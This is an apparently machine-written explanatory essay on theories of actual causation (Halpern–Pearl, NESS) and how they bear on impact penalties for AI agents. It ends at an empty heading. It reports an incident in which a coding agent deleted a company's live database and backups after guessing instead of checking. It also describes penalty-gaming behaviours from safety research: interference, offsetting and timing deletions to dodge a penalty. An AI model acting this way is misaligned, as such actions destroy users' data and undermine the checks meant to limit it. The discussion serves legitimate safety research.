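# Actual causation and the attribution of downstream effects to an AI agent

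## What it means to ask which effects are the agent's

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it brought about. Courts need an account of it to decide who pays for an injury, and engineers need one to trace a crash to a faulty part. Philosophers have long argued over how to define it. Most recent definitions descend from David Lewis's work in 1973, and in 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a mathematical one. Designers of AI agents, which act through software tools as well as answer questions, now face the same problem. An agent's actions become part of the history of countless later events, and a designer who wants to limit the agent's effects has to decide which of those events count as effects of the agent.

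Suppose a software firm stores a medical clinic's bookings in a database and runs a maintenance agent that frees up disk space at night. One night the agent deletes the table that holds the bookings. In the morning an engineer notices and restores a backup, but mistakenly picks one that is several months old, and the clinic loses its bookings. Are the lost bookings an effect of what the agent did?

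There is a decent case for either answer. Without the deletion, nobody would have restored anything, and the clinic would have opened as usual. But a good backup was available, and until the engineer picked the wrong one, the deletion was a minor problem that would have taken a few minutes to fix.

The case is invented, but it resembles a real one. On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, in a single call to the cloud provider Railway. PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some could not find records for people who were arriving to pick up their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Railway eventually recovered the data. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had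 guessed where it should have checked. But Crane put more weight on the systems around the agent, as Jacobs reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026). Railway's interface let one call wipe a storage volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach from one environment into another. A person who deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to reverse the decision, and Railway has since extended that delay to calls like the agent's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. If any one of these things had been different, the customers would quite possibly have kept their reservations.

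### Why a designer needs an answer

A designer who wants an agent to do its task and otherwise leave the world alone has to specify in code, in advance, which effects count as the agent's, whereas a court can decide such questions one at a time, after the fact.

Many agents learn from a reward, a number that training pushes them to make as large as possible. The designer can write down what the task is worth, but nobody can write down everything that the agent should leave intact along the way. One proposed remedy is an impact penalty, a cost that the designer subtracts from the reward for changes that the agent makes to the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at step t as

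r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, and d measures how far the resulting state lies from a baseline state s′, which represents the imagined course of events used for comparison. The number β sets how much impact matters relative to the task. The hope is that a well-chosen β makes the penalty large enough to stop a robot from knocking over a vase it could walk around, but small enough to let it break eggs when someone has asked for an omelette. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses the same form for an AI's goals as a whole, U = u − μR, where u represents the task and R the impact. It also sets an upper limit on u but not on R, so that no success at the task can outweigh unlimited disruption.

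The obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent started work, fails as soon as anything else changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because an eaten dish is an irreversible change and the penalty covers irreversible changes whoever makes them. Similarly, each booking the clinic's receptionist entered would make the table differ from the maintenance agent's baseline, so the agent would gain by locking the receptionist out.

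*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact definition of this failure, which it calls interference. The reward for the task is set to zero, so that only the impact term remains. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some way of behaving then earns more than the default course, such as doing nothing.

So the comparison had better be with a world that moves on without the agent. There are two common ways to build one.

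**Doing nothing from the start.** The baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since its deployment. Armstrong and Levinstein use a version in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to stop him. But suppose the maintenance agent's job is to rescue the bookings table from a failing disk. In the do-nothing world, the disk fails and the table is lost. Once the agent has saved the table and collected its reward, every further step with the table intact counts as a deviation from the baseline, so the agent can reduce its penalty by deleting the table. Krakovna and colleagues found this behaviour, called offsetting, in another toy world, where the agent took a vase off a conveyor belt for the reward and then put it back on the belt to break.

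**Doing nothing from the present step on.** Here the imagined world shares the agent's whole history up to its latest action, but the agent does nothing in place of that action. Each change counts once, when it happens, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. However, this comparison can miss delayed effects. Just after the deletion, the clinic has not yet lost anything for good. By the time the engineer restores the wrong backup, the deletion is in the past of both worlds, so the bookings vanish from both and the agent is not penalized for the loss. To catch such effects, designers simulate both worlds forward, with the agent idle in each, and compare later outcomes as well.

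The simulation helps only partly. In the 2020 paper, an agent has to open its front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the step-by-step baseline, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. The broken vase is then part of the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Closing it does reduce the penalty if the comparison is with a world in which the agent never left the house. Krakovna and colleagues had favoured the step-by-step baseline in 2018 because it avoids offsetting, but in 2020 they recommended counting from the start because that gives the agent a reason to close the door.

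Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of these proposals, point to another oddity of the step-by-step baseline. When a self-driving car is halfway round a bend, the baseline is a world in which the agent does nothing from then on and the car crashes. They are also less concerned about offsetting than most, since closing the door behind oneself is offsetting too, and people want it. They worry instead about an agent that reverses something it did long ago, after other people have made plans around the change. Nobody seems to have found a baseline without some defect of this kind, and the field still uses inaction. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes work on side effects as typically penalising departures from a no-action baseline.

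These proposals share an assumption about causation, which the 2020 paper makes explicit. Krakovna and colleagues write that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but "the agent does not cause these outcomes", so they are not side effects of its actions. On this view, an outcome is attributable to the agent if it would not have occurred had the agent done nothing. *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, a post on the Alignment Forum, openly states the same aim, which is to find a method of comparing imagined worlds that picks out the effects for which the agent is responsible. It calls the failure in the sushi restaurant clinginess. The post ends with a trade-off, since a rule that doesn't attribute other people's choices to the agent also lets the agent do harm through those people.

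### The example as a structural model

Testing that assumption about causation requires stating it more exactly, which starts with separating two kinds of causal claim. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim about a tendency across many people. A claim of actual causation is about a particular case, for example that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year. Halpern (2015) gives this example in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. A general claim can be true even when a particular case doesn't fit the tendency. It may be true that deletions by maintenance agents generally do no lasting harm, because engineers nearly always restore the right backup, and also true that this deletion caused this clinic to lose its bookings. Safety statistics bear on the general claim, but the question about the clinic is one of actual causation.

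Halpern's tool for such questions is the structural model, which consists of a set of variables and an equation for each that states how the other variables fix its value. A model of the clinic's bad morning needs three variables of this sort:

- D is 1 if the agent deletes the table and 0 if it does not.
- R is what the engineer restores: nothing, the right backup or the wrong backup.
- L is 1 if the clinic loses its bookings and 0 if it keeps them.

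Two more variables, U₁ and U₂, take their values from outside the model. (The technical word is exogenous; D, R and L are endogenous.) U₁ is 1 if the agent's settings list the table as unused, and U₂ is 1 if someone has mislabelled the backups. The equations are:

- D = U₁.
- R = nothing if D = 0; the wrong backup if D = 1 and U₂ = 1; the right backup if D = 1 and U₂ = 0.
- L = 1 if R is the wrong backup, or if D = 1 and R is nothing; otherwise L = 0.

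The last equation covers a case that did not happen. If the engineer had restored an old backup over an intact table, the bookings would still have been lost.

On that night, U₁ and U₂ were both 1. Solving the equations in order gives D = 1, then R = the wrong backup, then L = 1, which is what happened. To find what would have happened otherwise, one performs an intervention, which means replacing the equation for one variable with a chosen value and recomputing whatever depends on it. Setting D to 0 replaces "D = U₁" with "D = 0". The engineer then has nothing to restore, and L is 0.

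Unlike learning a fact, an intervention leaves everything upstream unchanged. Someone who hears that the firm's table survived the night might infer that the firm is careful and probably labels its backups properly. Setting D to 0 in the model supports no such inference, and U₂ stays at 1. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty works like learning a fact, because it compares the probabilities of future worlds given that the AI came on with their probabilities given that it did not. They remark that a designer who cares specifically about the AI's causal consequences may prefer a counterfactual comparison, but they use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity.

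With interventions in hand, the but-for test is short. An event X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both actually happened and there is some other value x′ such that, with X set to x′, the outcome does not happen. These are the settings that matter for the clinic:

| Setting | D | R | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | wrong backup | 1 |
| D set to 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |
| R set to the right backup | 1 | right backup | 0 |
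| R set to nothing | 1 | nothing | 1 |

The agent's deletion passes the test (second row), and so does the engineer's choice (third row). Restoring the wrong backup left the clinic no worse off than if the engineer had done nothing (fourth row). The engineer's choice still passes because at least one alternative would have saved the bookings, which is all the test requires.

So the lost bookings are an effect of both the agent's action and the engineer's. The test does not rank these causes or divide the outcome between them. Adding variables to the model can add causes. If the mislabelling has its own equation, for example, it is a third but-for cause.

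The test can also leave out an event that obviously belongs on the list. Suppose the firm had an old clean-up script due to delete the same table an hour later, and the same mix-up over the backups would have followed. Setting D to 0 would then no longer save the bookings, so the agent's deletion would fail the test even though the agent deleted the table. An impact penalty that compares the final state with a do-nothing baseline has the same flaw, because the clinic loses its bookings either way. Cases like this are the main reason Halpern and Pearl went beyond the but-for test.

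### Three uses for an answer

Halpern concedes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of actual causation is the right one. He thinks the best one can hope for is to show that a definition is useful. It is therefore important to say what the definition will be used for. For an AI agent's effects, there are three uses, which people tend to conflate.

One use of attribution is to penalise plans in advance, as impact penalties do. At that point there are only forecasts, such as the chance that somebody will pick the wrong backup, and no outcome to trace back. Suppose the engineer had picked the right backup. An investigator would find no lost bookings and so no cause of them. But the agent's plan was just as careless when the agent chose it, so a penalty on plans should be the same in both cases. The penalty also has to hold up in training, because an agent that gains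 from a loophole may well find it, even if people applying the same rule might not.

Assigning responsibility afterwards is a different task. The firm's investigators have the logs and know which backup the engineer chose. If they want to prevent a repeat, a long list of causes is useful, because they could fix any but-for cause. Crane's complaints about confirmations, tokens and the placement of backups form such a list, and the agent's guess is one entry on it.

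Deciding liability is narrower still. A court has to decide whether a particular person or company must pay. The agent has no money, so the dispute is about the firm that ran it or the provider that gave it access. The but-for test is the standard starting point in law too, but making everyone it identifies pay for every downstream harm would leave courts with endless claims, so the law also limits how remote a harm may be.

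A rule that serves one of these purposes well can fail badly at another. A court might reasonably decide that the engineer's blunder relieves the agent's owner of liability. But if a designer writes the same rule into an impact penalty, the agent isn't penalized for any harm that comes through an engineer's mistake. If the penalty instead follows the investigators' generous rule, the agent is penalized for every loss its work makes possible, including losses from other people's mistakes, so it has a reason to keep the engineer away from the backups altogether.

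## Preemption and the Halpern–Pearl definition

Because the clean-up script would have deleted the clinic's table anyway, this is a case of preemption. In preemption, one cause brings about the outcome, and a backup that would have done the same is cut off or comes too late. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Most people agree that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not. But both throws fail the but-for test, because the bottle would have shattered without either one of them as long as the other child had thrown.

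Philosophers distinguish early from late preemption. In early preemption, the cause stops the backup cause from getting started. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers 2026) quotes Christopher Hitchcock's story about a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot the victim if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee fires, so the supervisor never does. In late preemption, the backup cause is already under way when the outcome happens, like Billy's rock. The clean-up script could be an example of either. The preemption is early if the scheduler skips the job because the agent has already deleted the table, and late if the script runs at midnight and stops with an error because the table is gone.

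The distinction mattered to Lewis's 1973 theory, which counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependence linked them. Early preemption usually leaves such a chain. Once the supervisor has held her fire, the victim's death depends on the bullet in flight, and the bullet's flight depends on the trainee pulling the trigger. The rock-throwing case has no such chain, because Billy's rock is on its way the whole time. Doubts about preemption later led Lewis to revise the theory fairly radically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. Halpern and Pearl kept the but-for test and changed the circumstances in which one applies it.

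### The three conditions

Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If one holds that fact fixed and imagines that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle stays whole. To make this exact, Halpern uses five variables, each either 1 or 0. ST and BT stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, SH and BH for each rock hitting the intact bottle, and BS for the bottle shattering. The equations are:

- SH = ST.
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0; otherwise BH = 0.
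- BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1; otherwise BS = 0.

Both children throw, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

The definition needs a little notation. M is the model and u is the setting of its exogenous variables. "(M, u) ⊨ φ" means that φ is true when one solves the equations, and "[X ← x′]φ" means that φ would be true after an intervention setting X to x′. The symbol ¬ means "not". X may be one variable or several. In the 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

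- **AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The cause and the outcome both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other endogenous variables, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. With some facts held as they really were, changing X prevents the outcome.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping it and sneezing.

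The set W, its actual values and the alternative x′ make up the witness. For Suzy's throw, the witness holds BH at 0 and sets ST to 0, and the bottle survives. Billy's throw has no witness, because if he doesn't throw, Suzy's rock still hits, and holding other variables at their actual values can't change that. When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is still a cause.

### Why there are three versions

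The versions of 2001, 2005 and 2015 share AC1 and AC3 and differ only in AC2. In 2001 Halpern and Pearl let W take any values, including values it never had. One could show that Suzy's throw was a cause by supposing that Billy hadn't thrown, since the bottle then shatters only if she throws. But the same trick works for Billy if one supposes that Suzy hadn't thrown. So the 2001 version splits AC2 into two parts:

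- **AC2(a).** The endogenous variables divide into two groups, Z (which contains X) and W, and there are values x′ and w such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
- **AC2(b).** For every subset Z′ of Z, with z as its actual values, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z]φ.

The second part tests sufficiency. The outcome must still happen when one restores X to its actual value, leaves W as altered, and returns any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this test because if Suzy doesn't throw and BH goes back to its actual value of 0, the bottle survives even though Billy throws.

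In 2003 Hopkins and Pearl found a case that this version got wrong. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires his own gun. The equation for the prisoner's death is P = (A ∧ B) ∨ C, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". In this case, A loads B's gun, B doesn't fire, and C shoots the prisoner. A's loading didn't cause the death, because nobody fired B's gun. The 2001 version nevertheless makes it a cause, because if B had fired and C hadn't, the prisoner would have died only if A had loaded the gun, and this contingency satisfies AC2(b). By the same reasoning, an agent that left a deletion command in a shared folder, where nobody ran it, would count as a cause of the loss of a table that someone else deleted.

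The 2005 version strengthens the second part. The outcome must now happen even if only some of the variables in W take their altered values and the rest follow their equations:

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z]φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z

In the prisoner's case, one can stop C from shooting without changing what B does. B still doesn't fire, so the prisoner lives and A's loading is no longer a cause.

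Halpern's 2015 version allows W to take only its actual values. Restoring X then gives back the actual world, where the outcome happened, so the definition no longer needs the second part. Loading the gun is not a cause under this version, since C's shot kills the prisoner whatever A does.

Halpern proved that any event that is a cause, or part of a cause, under the 2015 version is also a cause under both earlier ones. (An event can be only part of a cause when several have to change together, as may happen if two were each enough for the outcome.) Any single event that is a cause under the 2005 version is also a cause under the 2001 version, because the 2005 condition includes everything the 2001 condition required. But an event can be a cause under both earlier versions without being one under the 2015 version. Suppose candidate A beats B by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate, C, gets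 none. Under the earlier versions, the two people who voted for B are causes of A's victory. If eight of A's supporters had voted for C, A would still have won by nine to eight, but if one of B's voters had also switched to C, there would have been a tie. The 2015 version doesn't allow the eight votes to be changed in this way, because those people actually voted for A.

It also makes causes easier to compute, though they are still hard:

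| Version | Values allowed for W | Deciding whether something is a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | any, subject to AC2(b) | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2005 | any, subject to the stronger AC2(b) | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2015 | actual values only | D₁ᴾ-complete; NP-complete for a single event |

A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a "yes" answer when given the right clue. Here the clue is the witness, and checking it takes one pass through the equations. Finding it may take much longer, since thirty candidate variables for W give about a billion possible sets, and no known method for NP-complete problems is fast in every case. The 2001 problem is a level harder because even a proposed witness must be checked against all the subsets in AC2(b). The classes beginning with D combine a search for a witness with a proof that no smaller cause exists, which AC3 requires when a cause has several parts.

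### The clean-up script worked through

Say that the agent deletes the table at eleven at night and the script is due to run at midnight. The mix-up over the backups is the same either way, so the model can leave the engineer out. D and L are as before, S is 1 if the script is on the schedule, and SD is 1 if the script deletes the table. The equations are

SD = S ∧ ¬D

L = D ∨ SD

On that night D and S were both 1, so SD was 0 and L was 1.

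| Setting | D | S | SD | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D set to 0, SD held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the but-for test, which the agent's deletion fails. In the third row, SD keeps its actual value and the bookings survive, so AC2 holds. AC1 holds because the deletion and the loss both happened, and AC3 holds because a single event has no smaller part. The agent's deletion is therefore a cause of the loss, even though the clinic would have lost its bookings anyway.

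The script's place on the schedule is not a cause, because the agent's deletion destroys the bookings with or without it. Changing both the deletion and the schedule would save the bookings, but AC3 excludes the pair as a cause because the deletion is already a cause alone. These conclusions depend on including SD in the model, since without it nothing would distinguish the agent from the script.

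*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a lending decision with the same equations. A bank rejects every woman outright and checks the credit of men. Alice, who has bad credit, is turned down. As a man she would have failed the credit check, and with good credit she would still have been rejected as a woman, so neither her sex nor her credit passes the but-for test. But she never actually failed a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and change her sex, she gets the loan, which identifies her sex as the cause.

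The third row describes a night when the script was scheduled and the table was there, but the script left it alone. This is impossible under the model's own equations. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, raises the same objection to the rock-throwing example, since in Halpern's model Billy never misses an intact bottle. The usual defence is that the row is a way of ignoring the backup to see what the agent's own act did, not a prediction. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, finds this defence incomplete because the debate has focused on how to ignore a backup and given almost no attention to why anyone should want to.

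### Should the agent pay for a loss that was coming anyway?

This is a practical question for the designer of an impact penalty, because a penalty that compares the final state with a do-nothing baseline does not count the bookings against the agent.

The case for penalizing the agent is that it did the harm. It deleted a table that the clinic was using, and it would have done so even without the script, which it may not have known about. Also, a loss that looks inevitable at eleven might not happen, because someone could notice the script at half past and cancel it. A penalty based on forecasts can partly account for this. If there was a one in ten chance of cancellation, the agent would receive a tenth of the full penalty. But that estimate would typically come from the agent's own model of the world, and the higher the probability the model assigns to the script running, the smaller the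 penalty.

On the other hand, the agent made no difference to the clinic. If the agent leaves the table alone to avoid a penalty, the script still deletes it an hour later and nobody benefits. Penalizing the agent could also interfere with ordinary work, because impact penalties usually count harmless changes as well as harmful ones. An agent that cleared temporary files an hour before the nightly purge would be penalized for changes that were about to happen anyway.

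For an investigation, the first argument seems clearly better, because the firm needs to know that its agent deletes live tables, and the script was a coincidence. For a penalty, the choice is less clear. Imposing no penalty is reasonable if the backup cause is certain to do the damage anyway, but an agent will seldom know that, and a rule that excuses the agent whenever it expects someone else to do the damage is easy to abuse.

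Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who worked on the clinginess problem, looked for a comparison of imagined worlds that would penalize the agent in such cases. At each step, his method simulates one world in which the agent follows its plan through that step and then stops, and another in which it stops one step earlier. It penalizes effects that appear only in the first world, provided they also appear at the same time under the full plan. An effect counts as something that would have happened anyway only if the second world contains one that matches it in time, manner and the objects involved. In Turner's example, an asteroid is going to hit the Earth, and an agent that causes an impact of its own is penalized unless its impact matches the asteroid's in all three respects.

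In the clinic's case, the method penalizes the agent for deleting the table at eleven, because the table still exists then in the other world. It doesn't penalize the agent for the missing bookings at eight in the morning, because by then they are gone in both worlds. The agent could avoid the first penalty by waiting until exactly midnight to delete the table. The method also assumes that the agent can simulate the two worlds perfectly.

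Dating the effects has another drawback. If the table's deletion at 00:01 is a separate event from its deletion at midnight, an engineer who delays the script by a minute is a but-for cause of the later deletion. Anyone who tries to prevent a loss and only postpones it would count as a cause of it. Halpern and Pearl also tried dated variables for the rocks, but this changed nothing essential in their analysis, and they got the right answer about Suzy without the dates.

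### Dyrkolbotn's objection

Dyrkolbotn accepts that Suzy's throw was a cause and Billy's was not, but thinks the 2015 version gives this result for a bad reason. It excludes Billy's throw through AC3, the condition that a cause should have no unnecessary parts, and Dyrkolbotn gives a case where AC3 seems to exclude the wrong person.

Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and he dies. Bob would have lived if Julie had given him nothing, which she could have done, so her act is a but-for cause. AC3 then excludes any larger cause that combines her act with Jane's, so Jane's act is not part of any cause of Bob's death. But suppose Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose. Bob would then have lived only if both women had acted differently, so Jane's act is part of a cause, even though both women did exactly what they did in the first case. Jane's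 act also becomes part of a cause if Julie is replaced by two people who each give Bob 99 per cent of a lethal dose, although Jane's share of the poison is then smaller.

Similarly, suppose the clinic's database fails once 100 gigabytes of log files have built up. The maintenance agent writes 50 gigabytes, another program writes 100, and the database fails. If the other program could have written nothing, the agent's 50 gigabytes are not part of the cause under this definition. An agent penalized according to the definition could therefore add to a dangerous buildup without penalty whenever something else was adding enough to do the damage alone.

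Dyrkolbotn's remedy is the principle that preemption requires proof. A theory may dismiss an apparent cause only if some variable that is not itself a cause shows that something blocked it. Billy's throw can be dismissed because BH = 0 shows that his rock didn't hit the bottle, and the clean-up script can be dismissed because SD = 0 shows that it deleted nothing. Jane's act can't be dismissed, because no variable in the model shows that Julie's poison stopped Jane's from working. If Julie's poison did stop it, the modeller should add a variable for the mechanism. The 2001 and 2005 versions both count Jane's act as a cause, but the 2005 version violates the principle in a more contrived case, where two doses of antidote together act like a dose of poison.

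Halpern discussed a case like Jane's in 2015, though Dyrkolbotn later thought the literature had overlooked such cases. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 version, only A is a cause. Under the earlier versions, B is a cause too, but only if A could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms. Halpern isn't sure which answer is right, and notes that B would typically count as a contributor in law. He suggests handling the case with a separate measure of blame that accounts for what B knew. If B couldn't tell how much A would dump, B gets some blame even without being a cause, but this doesn't explain why B's pollutant had no part in killing the fish.

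Dyrkolbotn's own principle doesn't fully avoid the problem either. Suppose Julie could only have given a whole dose or nothing. Then no amount she could have given would make Jane's half dose decisive, so Jane's act never qualifies as an apparent cause and the principle doesn't protect it. Any theory that finds causes by varying what people did seems to depend to some extent on what else they could have done.

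### How the definition stands now

Most work on actual causation still starts from the Halpern–Pearl definition. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls it the most influential account, but also lists rivals and notes that some authors prefer several definitions to one. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) applies all three versions to fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to show how component failures combine. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) generalises the definition beyond structural equations. It counts A as a cause of B if A is a but-for cause of B given some appropriate further fact C. The 2015 Halpern–Pearl version is a special case.

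The most persistent criticism concerns railway switches. An engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives just as it would have otherwise. Most philosophers deny that flipping the switch caused the arrival. But if one holds fixed that the train was not on the left-hand track and imagines that the engineer left the switch alone, the train never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause. Andreas and Günther (2022) argue that counterfactual accounts get this case wrong because of the strategy they use to solve preemption. Switch and preemption cases are closely related. If one treats the clean-up script's schedule as a fixed background fact, the clinic's equations become SD = ¬D and L = D ∨ SD, which are the equations of the switch.

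Halpern responds by adding a ranking of how normal different situations are. A situation in which the train fails to take the left-hand track when the switch points left is less normal than what actually happened, so it can't serve as a witness. Andreas and Günther once criticised this appeal to normality, but according to Beckers their own later definitions depend on something similar. Beckers tests those definitions with a case in which a trainee surgeon saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate. The case has the same structure as the assassin story, but here the backup is proper, and the later definitions imply that the trainee's operation didn't save the patient. By the same reasoning, the agent's deletion would not have caused the clinic's loss if company policy required the midnight clean-up, though it would be strange for the verdict to depend on that policy.

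The definition is also limited to deterministic worlds, as is the vast majority of work in the area, according to *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024). Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, drops this assumption by letting an equation allow several possible values. To handle preemption, the definition that Beckers built on this in 2025 removes the backup's link to the outcome instead of holding the backup at its actual value, and leaves the outcome open wherever the link would have settled it. For the clinic, the equation for L becomes "1 if D = 1; otherwise either 0 or 1". Without the deletion, the clinic might then have kept its bookings, which is enough to make the deletion a cause.

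Beckers defends this definition by arguing that causal claims serve to communicate a model's structure efficiently, rather than by relying on intuitions about examples. The definition still counts Suzy's throw, but not Billy's, as a cause. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* questions whether models of this kind can express everything that matters about actions unfolding over time.

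Because witnesses are hard to find, researchers have also looked for shortcuts. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) offers approximate algorithms for finding causes under the 2015 version. Instead of searching for a witness, Urbaniak and colleagues sample many possible sets of variables to hold fixed and score a candidate by how much of the sample reveals its effect on the outcome. They prove that, under certain conditions, the exact score is positive only for actual causes in Halpern's sense. An estimate from a finite sample can still miss a cause if very few sets reveal it, and in the worst case finding such a cause by sampling takes as much computation as checking every set.

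## Overdetermination and degrees of responsibility

Suppose the clean-up script runs at eleven instead of midnight, so that the script and the agent delete the bookings table at the same moment. (Most databases would make one command wait for the other, but suppose this one doesn't.) Neither deletion blocks the other, and either alone would have lost the bookings. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that two or more causes operate together and each is enough to produce the outcome alone. It is common outside thought experiments. Utrecht University's *Actual Causation & Responsibility* gives the example of plastic pollution in the ocean, which would still be polluted even if any one country had contributed no waste.

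The equation for the clinic's loss is still L = D ∨ SD, but SD no longer depends on D, and both equal 1. Setting only one of them to 0 leaves L at 1, so neither deletion caused the loss according to the but-for test.

With the midnight script, one could hold fixed the fact that the script deleted nothing, but here it did delete the table. The 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition allows one to suppose that the script had left the table alone. The bookings would then have survived only if the agent had left it alone too, so the agent's deletion is a cause. The same argument makes the script's deletion a cause. The 2015 definition doesn't allow that supposition when testing the agent's deletion alone, so the only way to save the bookings is to change both deletions together. Under this definition, the pair is the cause and each deletion is part of it.

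Halpern illustrates the difference with a forest fire. An arsonist drops a match, lightning strikes a tree, and the forest burns down. In one version the fire needs both (fire = match ∧ lightning), so each is a but-for cause and all the definitions agree. In the other version either is enough (fire = match ∨ lightning). Each is still a cause under the earlier definitions, but only the pair is a cause under the 2015 definition. The 2015 definition can therefore distinguish jointly necessary causes from separately sufficient ones, with the drawback that the lightning alone does not count as a cause in the second version.

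The distinction affects how to prevent a repeat. In the original clinic story, the deletion and the engineer's mistake were both necessary for the loss, so the firm could have saved the bookings by preventing either one. With two simultaneous deletions, it has to fix both programs.

### The NESS test

Courts have faced overdetermination in cases about merging fires. In *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 1927), a fire started by sparks from a locomotive merged with a second fire of unknown origin and destroyed Kingston's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The property would therefore have burned without the railway's fire, but the court still held the railway liable. American courts often handled such cases by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, but this test did not specify what makes a factor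 substantial.

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more exact test, the NESS test, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome. The agent's deletion, the mislabelled backups and the engineer's choice are together sufficient for the loss, without including the script's deletion in the set. The backups and the choice are not sufficient without the agent's deletion, so that deletion is a cause. The script's deletion is also a cause, because the same reasoning applies when it replaces the agent's deletion in the set.

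The test also handles preemption. The midnight script could have done the damage only if the table still existed at midnight. The table was already gone, so no set of actual conditions makes the script a cause.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American injury law, keeps the but-for test as its general rule and adds a rule for multiple sufficient causes. If each of several acts would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others, each counts as a factual cause. This holds even if the competing cause is innocent, such as lightning, though the *Kingston* court had suggested that a natural second fire might relieve the railway of liability. The commentary extends the analysis to a case in which three people lean on a parked car and it rolls off a mountain, when any two of them would have been enough. No one person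 was necessary or sufficient, but by what is essentially Wright's reasoning, all three are causes because each was necessary to a pair that was sufficient.

Dyrkolbotn objects that the NESS test, like the 2015 definition, doesn't count Jane's giving Bob half a lethal dose of poison as a cause of his death when Julie gives him a whole one. Any sufficient set that contains Jane's dose also contains Julie's, which is enough without it. This may seem right if Jane gave 1 per cent of a lethal dose, but much less so if she gave 99 per cent, and there is no obvious place to draw a line between them. Dyrkolbotn concludes that any contribution to the outcome should count as a cause.

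Wright replied to such cases by describing the larger contribution more weakly. Julie gave *at least* half a dose. That fact and Jane's half dose form a sufficient set, but only because Jane's half is in it. Likewise, the maintenance agent's 50 gigabytes of logs count as a cause of the database failure. The drawback is that the same argument makes a single stray log entry a cause. The Restatement accepts this and excludes trivial contributions from liability at a later stage.

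But if we may redescribe conditions freely, almost anything passes the test. Suppose Jane merely sneezed, while Julie gave a whole dose. Then either Jane didn't sneeze or Julie gave a whole dose. Together with the fact that Jane sneezed, this implies that Julie gave a whole dose, and therefore that Bob died. The sneeze is then a necessary element of a sufficient set. Wright replies that the set must be sufficient under causal laws, not just logic, and no causal law connects sneezes with poisoning. This seems a good answer for a court, which can take the general laws for granted and ask what happened in one case. It is less satisfying as a definition of causation, because it relies on the notion of a causal law.

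### Measuring responsibility

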